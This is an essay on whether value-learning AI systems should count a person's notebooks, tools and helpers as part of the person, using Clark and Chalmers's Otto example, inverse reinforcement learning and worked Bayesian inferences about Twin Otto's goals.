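# Should value learning treat a person's tools, notes and institutions as part of the person?

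## The extended mind, value learning and the question they raise together

The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be parts of a person's mind. Its best-known illustration comes from *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998). Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears of the exhibition too. He carries a notebook everywhere to write down new information and look up old information. He finds the museum's address in it and walks to 53rd Street.

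Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds while not thinking about it, and most of what anyone believes at a given moment is of this kind. Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto also believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, and that the entry in it was part of his belief. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and that being outside the skin makes no relevant difference in itself.

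They mean this literally. They imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who some time ago wrote down 51st Street by mistake. On their account, Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street, while Otto believes it is on 53rd.

The extended mind thesis sounds similar to an older idea, held by many philosophers, that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. What a thought about water refers to, for instance, would depend partly on what the liquid in the local rivers is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* distinguishes this idea, which concerns the content of thoughts, from the extended mind thesis, which concerns the physical things that carry that content. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the burn is still on the skin. Similarly, a thought's content could depend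 on the thinker's surroundings even if the thought is wholly in the head.

The main rival to the thesis is the embedded view, which Rupert presents in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). On this view, outside things influence and support thinking, often in unexpected ways, but are not parts of it. Rupert gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other person in the room. The man could keep a detailed picture of the room in his head and search it for a match with a stored picture of his friend, but glancing around for signs of life is much less work. A psychologist who ignored the room would therefore credit him with more inner computation than he performs, but on the embedded view the room is still not part of his thinking.

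The two camps can agree about nearly everything that Otto does with his notebook. They disagree about whether the unit to study is the organism in its surroundings or the organism and some of its surroundings together. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, describe this as the difference between having a causal influence on the mind and being a constituent of it. Rupert takes a good test case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Some elderly people cope at home but not in an institution, because home is full of landmarks and reminders that keep their habits of self-care going. On the embedded reading, these people lose supports when they move. Dennett goes further and describes the move as separating them from "large parts of their minds". Scaffolding is a word for such supports that is neutral between the two readings, and it covers tools, advisors and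 institutions as well as labels on kitchen cupboards.

Someone could consistently accept that the notebook is part of Otto's mind but deny that it is part of Otto, the person. Clark and Chalmers accept both claims, and regard Otto himself as a system made up of a biological organism and outside resources. Harris (2020), in *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, treats the claim about the person as a further thesis that needs its own defence, and notes that Clark had hesitated over it a year earlier.

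### Learning what a person wants

Engineers meet the same boundary when they build an AI system to serve someone, because the system needs to know what that person wants. Stating those wants in advance tends to go wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the examples of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and a robot vacuum cleaner whose designers reward it for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up.

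In value learning, a system infers what people want from what they do, say, write or arrange, instead of having it programmed in. The person whose wishes the system has to serve is called the principal, a term from economics, where an employer is the principal and an employee the agent. A principal can also be a group, and then somebody has to decide how to combine its members' wishes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises what it describes as the dominant approach, in which the system aims to satisfy the preferences of a single principal or the aggregate preferences of several.

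Much of the theory of value learning concerns one method, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning a designer supplies the goal, in the form of a numerical reward, and the machine searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method runs the other way. Behaviour goes in and an estimate of the goals behind it comes out. A robot that watches someone shuffle to the coffee machine every morning can work out that the person wants coffee. (The robot should not come to want coffee itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Its objective is that the person gets what the person wants.)

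To infer a person's goals from their behaviour, a learner needs a human model, meaning assumptions about how the person's beliefs, goals and errors produce actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many possible goals fit any given course of behaviour. Even caring about nothing fits, because a person who cared about nothing would have no reason to act differently. The assumptions usually used to choose among these possibilities are crude. In one common model, the person always picks the best available action, and in another, they pick better actions more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, say that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complicated than any of the standard models.

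Errors in a value learner's model of a person lead to errors about what the person wants. In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people know all the relevant facts cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, since no drink was available. It concludes that the person wanted something else, perhaps a walk. Its mistake about the person's beliefs causes a mistake about their desires because it observes neither and has to estimate both from the same behavior.

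The same sort of problem arises when a person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries several genres before discovering a preference for thrillers. A recommendation system that treated each early choice as an expert's would mistake genres the viewer was only trying out for genres the viewer liked. The paper warns that the problem becomes more pressing as assistants become more personal and have to infer preferences across many tasks.

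### Where the model draws the line

A model of a human contains a boundary between the person and the world, even if its designer never considered where to draw it. The formal set-up of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is typical. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the human and to the robot, and the human's goals, which only the human can see at the start. Anyone who applies such a scheme to Otto has to treat his notebook as part of either the person or the world.

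If the notebook counts as part of the world, then opening it is one of Otto's actions, and the learner will look for a goal behind it. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, and a learner that sees only the key-presses might infer that the person intends to reset them repeatedly. A learner could similarly conclude that Otto likes reading his notebook. If the notebook instead counts as part of Otto, opening it is a step in remembering and needs no more explanation than Inga's moment of thought. A competent designer can avoid the mistaken inference either way, for instance by modelling the notebook as a source of information that Otto lacks until he looks, but still has to choose whether to treat it as part of Otto or part of the world.

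Reinforcement learning usually draws the boundary between agent and environment inside the skin, so by the field's conventions the skin is not the obvious default. In "Finite Markov Decision Processes", a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. They add that the boundary can fall in different places for different purposes. In an exercise about driving, they ask students whether the driver's actions are the movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the turning force on the tyres, the twitches of the muscles or the choice of where to go, and whether there is any deep reason to prefer one answer.

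*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the value function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each situation, depends on where the boundary is drawn, even when the underlying problem is the same. Still, Jiang, Sutton and Barto are dividing up a decision problem, and they make no claim about what a person is. Sutton and Barto's rule would count Otto's legs as part of his environment. That kind of division is harmless when the aim is to make a robot arm move smoothly. But when the agent in the model is also the person the system serves, a boundary drawn for convenience can determine what the system treats as that person's own beliefs or wishes and what it treats as surroundings.

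Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, describes users who write their decisions, preferences and working habits into files that AI assistants load on demand. One such package, Second Brain Starter, keeps a running record and connects it to the user's email and messaging. Zhao thinks such systems can go from modelling a person's thinking to being part of it, provided that user and system adapt to each other over a long period, but admits that most files now in circulation are static descriptions that fall far short of this. *MemoSync* (2026), a study of software developers who manage a shared memory with AI agents, treats AI memory, with fewer qualifications, as gradually becoming part of its users' extended cognition. If Zhao is right about the stronger cases, an assistant that opens such a file is reading some of its principal's own thoughts, not just information about the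 principal.

### Four questions in one phrase

"Part of the person" covers several features that happen to go together inside the head. Inga's memory of the address is evidence of what she will do and why. When she acts on it, the decision is hers. Other people have no business altering it, and it has no interests apart from hers. Things outside the head can have some of these features and lack others, so a designer has to consider each one separately.

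An object can be evidence of what a person wants without being part of that person. Clowes and colleagues imagine somebody reading Otto's notebook while he sleeps. The reader finds the museum's address and can then predict where Otto will go if he wants to see the exhibition. A value learner could use the same entry in reverse, to infer from Otto's walk to 53rd Street that he wants to visit the museum. Very little follows from this about whether the notebook is part of Otto, since an old museum ticket in his coat pocket would also be evidence of his tastes, and nobody considers the ticket part of him.

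A person's notes may not carry the person's authority. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses "principal" to mean the one who directs the AI. Directing an AI takes more than leaving traces for it to find. Imagine an assistant that is booking a holiday and finds "cancel the gym" in the user's notes. The words are decent evidence that the user has thought about leaving the gym, but they may not authorize the assistant to end the membership. The line could be a passing thought from last winter, or a flatmate could have typed it.

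A separate question is whether a person's tools and notes are protected from interference as the person is. If someone changed 53rd to 51st in Otto's notebook overnight, that could be like turning a street sign round, or it could be closer to tampering with his memory. Clark and Chalmers expect that interfering with a person's surroundings will sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. Clowes and colleagues report a stronger claim by the philosophers Adam Carter and Orestis Palermos, that deliberately destroying a smartphone that has become part of someone's thinking could be as abhorrent as an assault on the brain. But we can protect things without first deciding whether they are part of someone's mind. Many countries, for example, forbid opening other people's letters, though no one supposes that a letter is part of its sender.

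Treating something as part of a person also raises the question of whether its own interests count. The question hardly arises for a notebook, but Clark and Chalmers allow that other people might hold some of a person's beliefs too. Their examples are one partner in a very close couple, a secretary, an accountant, and the waiter at a favourite restaurant who remembers which meals a customer likes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the agents in economic models are people with desires of their own, and the waiter is one of these. If a learner treated the waiter as part of the customer, it might mistake a recommendation of the fish for the customer's own memory of liking it, when the waiter recommended it only because the kitchen had too much. It would also have no place to record the waiter's own desires, such as wanting to go home at eleven.

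## What changes in the inference when the notebook counts as part of the person

Twin Otto's notebook wrongly lists the museum on 51st Street, when it is on 53rd. Suppose a value learner watches him walk to 51st Street, and assume for simplicity that he wants either to see the museum or to sit in a café on 51st. Before the walk, the learner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the museum and 0.1 to the café. How it should update those probabilities after the walk depends on where it thinks he believes the museum is.

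The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(goal | action, belief) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner multiplies the two terms on the right for each possible goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. P(goal) is the probability it gave that goal before the walk. The other term, which comes from the human model, is the probability that someone with that goal and that belief would act as Twin Otto did.

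Most work on value learning takes that term from the model in which people pick better actions more often than worse ones. Its usual names are the noisy-choice model and Boltzmann rationality, and its exact form is:

P(action | goal, belief) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here exp is the exponential function, and value is how good the action looks to the person, given what they want and believe. The number β sets how reliably they pick the best-looking action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows, they come closer to always picking it. Suppose β is 3, and Twin Otto values reaching his destination at 1 and reaching the other place at 0. Since exp(3) is about 20 and exp(0) is 1, about 20 times out of 21, or 95% of the time, he walks to the street where he thinks his destination is.

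A learner that assumes Twin Otto knows the museum's true address would expect him to go to 51st Street only 5% of the time if he wanted the museum, and 95% of the time if he wanted the café. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043 for the museum and 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095 for the café. After scaling, the museum's probability is about 0.31, so the learner infers that he probably wants the café. If he makes the same walk next week, from the same uncorrected entry, the museum's probability drops to 0.02. Assuming a noisier walker only makes the probability fall more slowly. With β = 1, it is 0.77 after the first walk.

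A learner that treats the notebook entry as his belief assumes he thinks the museum is on 51st Street. He would then walk there 95% of the time whichever of the two places he wanted. The walk is therefore no evidence of which one he wants, and the learner is right to stay at 0.9.

### The notebook as an outside object

This doesn't favour the extended mind thesis, because a learner built on the embedded view can do just as well. It can treat the notebook as an object in the world, like a street sign, that Twin Otto consults before he sets off. If he always consults it and reads it correctly, then by the time he chooses a direction he believes that the museum is on 51st Street. The rest of the calculation and the answer are the same as before.

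| What the learner assumes | Chance of walking to 51st if he wants the museum | Chance of walking to 51st if he wants the café | Probability of the museum after the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| He knows the true address | 5% | 95% | 0.31 |
| The notebook entry is his belief | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| The notebook is an outside object that he reads without error | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |

Clark and Chalmers considered a description of Otto much like the one in the bottom row. On that description, before opening the notebook he believes only that the museum is at whatever address the notebook gives. They rejected it as "one step too many" because explaining nearly everything Otto does would require the same extra step. They objected that the description is needlessly complicated. They did not argue that it predicts different behaviour, and in this example it doesn't.

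The boundary can also be redrawn for Inga, who keeps the address in her head. Clark and Chalmers mention Herbert Simon's suggestion that even ordinary memory is in effect an outside resource, which the real inner processes search much as they would search a room. They suspect this view would make the mind too small for most people's tastes, but a learner could model Inga that way and reach the same probabilities as before. Taking account of what the notebook says matters a great deal to the inference, but which side of the boundary the learner puts it on makes no difference. A learner with a perfect model of Twin Otto's brain and no knowledge of his notebook could not predict which street he would walk to, since Otto has the same brain and walks to a different street.

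The models make different predictions once the notebook stops working perfectly. Suppose Twin Otto leaves it on a bus. A learner that treats "believes the museum is on 51st" as a fixed fact about him will still expect him to go to 51st Street, while one that models the notebook as an object will expect him to look for it or ask for directions. This counts against a crude version of the extended view, but not against a careful one, which can say that if the entry was part of his belief, he lost the belief with the notebook, much as a person can lose a memory after a stroke. Clark and Chalmers point out that brains also suffer damage and loss, and that people temporarily lose some of their capacities when they are asleep or drunk.

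Unreliable reading is a similar case. Suppose Twin Otto misreads his museum entry one time in five, taking 51 for 53, but never misreads the café's address. This time the learner sees him walk to 53rd Street. If it equates his belief with the written text, it can explain the walk only as random noise, which is equally likely with either goal, so its probability that he wants the museum stays at 0.9. If it models reading as a step that can go wrong, that probability rises to 0.98, because a misreading on the way to the museum is by far the most likely explanation. Again, a supporter of the extended view can add the same step and call it faulty recall. The learner needs some such step anyway, because if it treated every entry as a current belief, it could credit him with knowledge he no longer uses.

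Repairing the inference cannot remove the disagreement about what the AI may alter. An assistant could get Twin Otto to the museum by changing 51 to 53 in his notebook while he slept. His walks could not show whether this would be correcting a sign or tampering with his memory, so the assistant's designers have to decide on some other basis what it may do.

### Inferring beliefs and wants together

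A learner usually has to infer a person's beliefs as well as their preferences, because most people do not carry their beliefs in a form that a machine can read. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers both from a person's choices. In one example, a simulated person walks through a small grid of streets containing a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. The program considers many combinations of how much the person likes each place, their beliefs about which places are open, how noisily they choose and how strongly they favour immediate pleasures over later ones. It then calculates how probable each combination is, given the path.

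In one of their cases, the person takes a long route to the vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding the temptation of a donut store on the shorter route. The long route also leads towards the noodle shop, so the person may have set out for noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The program keeps both explanations and records how beliefs and wants depend on each other. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, the path is best explained by a strong liking for noodles, but if the person did not think it was open, the path is no evidence about noodles either way. Similarly, what Twin Otto's walk shows about his taste for museums depends on where he thinks the museum is.

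Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. They asked 71 people to explain one of two paths in their own words and sorted the answers into four kinds. For each path, the people and the program agreed on the three most likely kinds, and explanations based on false belief or plain preference ranked higher than those based on temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw someone visit the donut store twice and the vegetarian café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the human judges thought so. With a margin of seven points either way, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split, but it shows that many people do more than count choices. A version of the program that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for donuts.

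Later work generalized this approach. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) defines a joint probability over a person's goal and the whole sequence of their beliefs, given everything they have done. *AutoToM* (2025) proposes its own model of the person, with beliefs, goals or whatever else seems relevant to the question, and adjusts it as it goes, so the designers no longer fix the model in advance. This helps only if the proposals cover enough possibilities. A system that never proposed the notebook as a source of Twin Otto's beliefs would have to explain his walk some other way.

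### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from errors

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which kinds of mistake their simulated people could make. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner needs some assumption of this kind. They divide a person into a reward function, which records what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, but any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The proof only requires picking a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

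More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Twin Otto's behaviour fits the sensible explanation that he wants to see the museum and trusts his notebook. It fits equally well with his wanting nothing and walking the same route anyway, wanting only to make each movement he makes, or hating every step and always choosing what he hates most.

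Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann found that this preference does not rule out these alternatives. They measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any reasonable programming language, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a few lines of code can generate each of them from the behaviour itself. Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and pursues it as badly as possible.

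They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is also much longer than the absurd ones, because a full account of a person's biases has to include much arbitrary detail. In one well-known experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete planner would have to include the size of that difference. Even without this argument, the reversed explanation makes simplicity an unsafe guide.

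This also limits what a value learner can take from Clark and Chalmers's remark that "in an explanation, simplicity is power". They were comparing two accounts of Otto that agree about what he wants. Even if they are right that counting the notebook as part of his mind is simpler, the simplest account of his behaviour may still get his wants wrong.

People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. "Otto believes what he has written down" would be a good candidate. Designers can build that assumption into a learner by counting the notebook as part of Otto, or by having the learner assume that Otto trusts his notebook. The learner can also read Otto's entry, whereas it has to guess what Inga remembers. But it still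 has to assume that Otto acts on what he has written.

A learner could also discover how a person goes wrong by watching them pursue known goals. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people in random grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to temptation, and some were too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. They trained a neural network on 7,000 examples that included the person's goals. The network learned how such a person plans, then inferred the goals in 1,000 new examples. In another version, they gave the network none of the goals and started it from the assumption that people plan nearly perfectly, which it then adjusted.

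The researchers scored each method by the share of the best possible reward a robot would earn if it pursued the inferred goals. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, the method that assumed perfect choice earned 67% and the one that assumed noisy choice earned 80%. Learning the planner from known goals earned 90%, and learning it from the assumption of near-perfect planning earned 86%. With neither known goals nor that assumption, the score fell to 3%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest.

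Shah and colleagues nonetheless called their findings mixed. A neural network only approximates planning, and when the person was perfectly rational, an exact calculation earned 98%, while the network that had learned from known goals earned 87%. They concluded that the network lost more from its inaccuracy than it gained from its flexibility. Their figures support this for people who choose consistently, but when the person was rational apart from some random noise, the exact calculation earned only 9% and the network earned 91%.

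*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real case in which known goals reveal beliefs. A professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game. Researchers could assume this goal and, with some further restrictions on the server's beliefs, infer from the direction of each serve what the server believed about the chances of winning with it. A learner could do something similar with Twin Otto. If his daughter sends him on a few errands, the learner knows where he means to go and can find out that he goes to whatever location is written in his notebook. It can then apply this finding when it does not know his goal.

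### What an arranged room reveals

A learner can sometimes find out what people want without seeing them do anything. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, but the vase is unbroken. If she had not cared about it, she would quite possibly have knocked it over by now.

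For each set of preferences that Alice might have, their algorithm considers the sequences of actions she could have taken before the robot arrived and adds up the probabilities of those that end with the room as it is now. The noisy-choice model gives the probability of each action. The algorithm then looks for the preferences that make the present state of the room most probable, and the robot acts on both these preferences and its instructions.

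Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in a few small simulated worlds. The robot walked round the vase. In an orchard where it had no instructions, it saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and picked some. In another world, a toy train periodically needed a fresh battery, and one of the two spare batteries was already gone. The robot inferred that Alice was willing to use up batteries to keep the train going. Two rival methods penalised the robot for changing its surroundings. They counted using a battery as damage, so the robot let the train stop when its instructions did not mention the train.

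The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot broke it. The robot did better when it had no idea where Alice had started, because it had to allow for routes that passed the vase, and so it avoided the vase. The researchers also assumed that the robot knew exactly how its world worked and which features of it might matter. They point out that people value some things they did nothing to bring about, such as oxygen in the atmosphere, and the algorithm would not infer that anyone cares about these.

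The vase and the basket of apples, like the old museum ticket in Otto's pocket, are evidence of what someone wants but not part of anyone. They are evidence because Alice could have left them in a different state. Otto could have left his notebook in a different state too, but a learner has to interpret it differently. If the learner assumed that the notebook, like the room, was already in the state its owner wants, it would infer that Twin Otto likes having "51st Street" written next to the museum's name, when he wanted the right address there and made a mistake. Unlike an unbroken vase, a notebook entry can be wrong, so the learner has to allow for mistakes before inferring what Otto wants.

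### How much a wrong human model costs

Watching Twin Otto misled the learner that assumed he had the true address, lowering its probability for the truth from 0.9 to 0.31. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect in simulations. They altered how simulated people plan, making some too optimistic, some short-sighted and some too sure of their control over chance events. When a learner treated these systematic mistakes as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the people's behaviour and kept its starting assumptions. Identifying the kind of mistake still helped when the learner misjudged how strong it was.

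They also found that a mistaken person can reveal more than a rational one, if the learner understands the mistake. If the café were next door to the museum on 53rd Street, anyone who knew both addresses would walk to 53rd Street in either case, so the walk wouldn't show which one they wanted. But if Twin Otto's notebook had the right address for the café and still put the museum on 51st Street, he would go to 51st only when he was looking for the museum. A learner that had read his notebook and saw him set off for 51st could raise its probability that he wants the museum from 0.9 to above 0.99.

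Researchers disagree about how accurate a human model has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a learner can get a person's wants badly wrong even when its model differs from the person's behaviour by an arbitrarily small amount. The person they construct to show this is rather artificial, though, because the behaviour departs from the model at exactly the points the learner observes. They also proved that, under further conditions, the expected error about the person's wants is at most a constant times the average gap between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions. One condition is, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less inclined to choose it. If these conditions hold, better human models should lead to better inferences.

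Hong and colleagues checked this with data from ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. A learner that modelled them as skilled therefore inferred the wrong position for the pad. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate prove that, with any of the standard human models, if the learner is even slightly wrong about what the person expects each action to lead to, the inferred preferences may be far from the real ones, and in the worst cases have almost nothing in common with them. Being wrong about β, by contrast, does no lasting harm, because given enough data it only changes the scale on which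 the learner measures the person's wants.

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure error. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that describe two sets of preferences. Skalse and Abate object that these numbers can be very close even when the preferences rank everything in opposite orders. They also think the conditions for the encouraging result will often not hold. Neither position is very reassuring about Twin Otto. His notebook is wrong by only one digit, but that makes him as wrong as he could be about where a walk to 51st Street will take him. Even if the learner's error were guaranteed to grow only in proportion to its misunderstanding of him, the error could still be very large.

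Work from 2026 has narrowed the problem but not removed it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats that behaviour does not determine a person's wants and beliefs unless the researcher adds restrictions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines the way a mistake about how the world works distorts the beliefs a system calculates, and through them the wants it infers. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that what the learner infers will serve about as well in new settings as the person's own behaviour would, even if the person is slightly mistaken about their objective or chooses more or less noisily than the learner assumes. The guarantee holds only if some set of wants close to the person's real ones explains everything they do. Twin Otto does not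 meet this condition. He is mistaken about an address, and a learner unaware of that could explain his walk only by a wish for the café, which is far from what he wants.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues recently showed that if someone's choices become good enough over time, an observer can work out which option is best for them. They also proved that, in general, no method can recover from this improvement alone how much the person cares about the other options. They get a stronger guarantee for people who choose noisily but whose own estimates of what is good for them become accurate. Both results depend on the person learning. Twin Otto may find no museum on 51st Street and forget this by evening, and he will then make the same mistake next month unless somebody corrects the notebook entry.

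When a model of a person leaves out something that affects their behavior, it tends to mistake the effect for a preference. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share several dishes at a meal. A standard model infers that each of them wanted to taste several dishes and that sharing was an efficient way to do so. It can't represent the possibility that they shared because of their relationship, so the paper adds relationships to the model. Similarly, the model that left out Twin Otto's notebook inferred that he liked coffee, when in fact the notebook had the wrong address.

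According to *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), most systems that learn from human feedback still assume that the human is either optimal or optimal with some noise. The paper describes methods by which a robot can notice that none of the goals it is considering explains what a person did, or that some aspect of the task remains unclear. The robot then asks the person to choose between two courses of action. With Twin Otto, it would still have to choose its question carefully. If it asked whether he would rather walk to 51st Street or 53rd, he would look in his notebook and answer 51st. To learn his goal, it would have to ask whether he wanted the museum or the café.

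## The argument from equal treatment of inner and outer processes

A learner can model Otto's notebook correctly without deciding whether it is part of his mind. The best-known argument that it is part of his mind rests on the idea that processes inside and outside the head deserve equal treatment. Clark and Chalmers introduce the idea with the video game Tetris, in which the player fits falling shapes into gaps at the bottom of the screen.

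A Tetris player can find out whether a shape fits by imagining it rotated or by pressing a button that rotates it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio estimated that rotating a shape through 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in imagination and about 300 on the screen, including about 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to discover whether a shape fits, as well as to position one that they already know will fit. They call pressing it to find out an epistemic action, meaning one that changes the world in order to make some thinking easier. Putting cement into a hole in a dam is not an epistemic action, because its purpose is to fill the hole.

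Clark and Chalmers next imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of the player's thinking, as ordinary imagination is. With the button, the computation is the same, but part of it happens outside the head, and whether that matters is the question in dispute. They conclude that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if we would readily count it as such were it inside. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark calls this the parity principle and describes it as a rule of thumb.

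The Tetris example must be changed before it can support the conclusion. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* points out that a games console running inside someone's skull would not by itself be thinking. A player who imagines a shape turning is conscious of it, whereas a screen is not a conscious picture of anything, wherever it is. The paper suggests comparing the screen with a brain process that merely causes the player's conscious picture of the shape, since the screen also causes such a picture. The changed example supports the conclusion only for someone who already counts such causes as part of the mind.

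### From thinking to believing

Even if turning a shape on a screen is part of thinking, all of a person's beliefs might still be in the brain. Clark and Chalmers acknowledge this, and they also allow that conscious experience might be wholly internal. They therefore need Otto for their argument about beliefs. His notebook also avoids a weakness of the Tetris button, which is available only at the console. Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

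1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the same part in explaining what he does and consciously thinks as standing beliefs in his brain.
2. Standing beliefs in Otto's brain are mental states of his.
3. Anything that plays the same part as one of a person's mental states is itself one of that person's mental states.
4. So the entries are mental states of Otto's. (From 1, 2 and 3.)
5. Anything that contains some of a person's mental states is part of that person's mind.
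6. So the notebook is part of Otto's mind. (From 4 and 5.)

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises has to accept its conclusion. Premise 3 extends the parity principle from processes to states such as beliefs. It is also a form of functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a pain because of its typical causes and effects, regardless of what it is made of. Functionalism is attractive partly because it allows for minds very different from ours, so that a Martian with green slime instead of neurons could still have beliefs.

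### Four conditions for an outside belief

Premise 1 is plausible for Otto's notebook, but not for every object with writing on it. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case, known as the trust-and-glue conditions, that make them willing to credit him with a belief.

The first is constant use. When the notebook contains something relevant, Otto rarely acts without checking it. This distinguishes the notebook from a guidebook he consults once. Someone who often answers "I don't know" without opening their organiser has a weaker claim to believe what it contains.

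Otto also has easy access to the information in his notebook. A belief has to be available to guide action when needed, and the notebook usually is, though he can't read it in the shower. The connection need not be fast. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street. They would hesitate to say this if she needed a psychotherapist's help to retrieve the address.

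The condition of automatic endorsement is that Otto accepts what he reads without checking it. This condition distinguishes his notebook from most advice, which people tend to weigh up first. Clark says the person should trust the information about as much as a clear memory, and he excludes Google on a mobile phone for this reason.

The disputed fourth condition, past endorsement, requires that Otto consciously accepted the information at some point and that it is in the notebook because he did. This excludes facts that he could look up but has never considered. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the condition because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously endorsing them, for instance if someone tampers with their memory. Clark leaves it out of his later list. Rupert argues in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* that both dropping and keeping the condition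 cause problems. If it is dropped, far too much information meets the other three conditions, a worry known as cognitive bloat. If it is kept, an outside belief depends on a conscious endorsement that happens inside the person. That makes the inside special after all, and it then seems more natural to call the notebook a tool.

The conditions are also too strict if each is required for having a belief. Rupert notes that people often fail to think of something they know, struggle to recall it, or distrust it when they do. The philosopher Mark Sprevak invented Martians who each break one of the conditions, as Wadham reports in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. One Martian quickly checks whether everything it remembers is plausible, yet still seems to have beliefs. In the comments on a blog post, *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment*, someone signing as "djc" and writing as one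 of the original authors replied that they had never offered the conditions as necessary and sufficient. That is a fair reading of the 1998 paper, which allows for borderline cases, but it means that checking the list of conditions cannot settle those cases.

### Notebooks and the psychology of memory

Rupert's main objection is to premise 1. Psychologists have found many regularities in how people remember, and a person who uses a notebook would show few of them.

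One feature of human memory is negative transfer, in which old learning gets in the way of new. Experimenters ask people to memorise a list of married couples, so that they can give the wife's name when they hear the husband's. They then announce that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and ask people to learn the new pairs. People learn these more slowly than the first list. Rupert sees no reason why this should happen to somebody who writes both lists down, since that person can read the right name from the second list.

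Another regularity is the generation effect. In an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, one group read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while a second group made up their own. When the experimenters later gave both groups "cow" and asked for its partner, the second group did significantly better. It should make no difference who made up the sentences if both groups could look up the answers in their notebooks. People also recall the beginning and end of a list better than the middle (the primacy and recency effects), but the middle of a written list is as easy to read as the rest.

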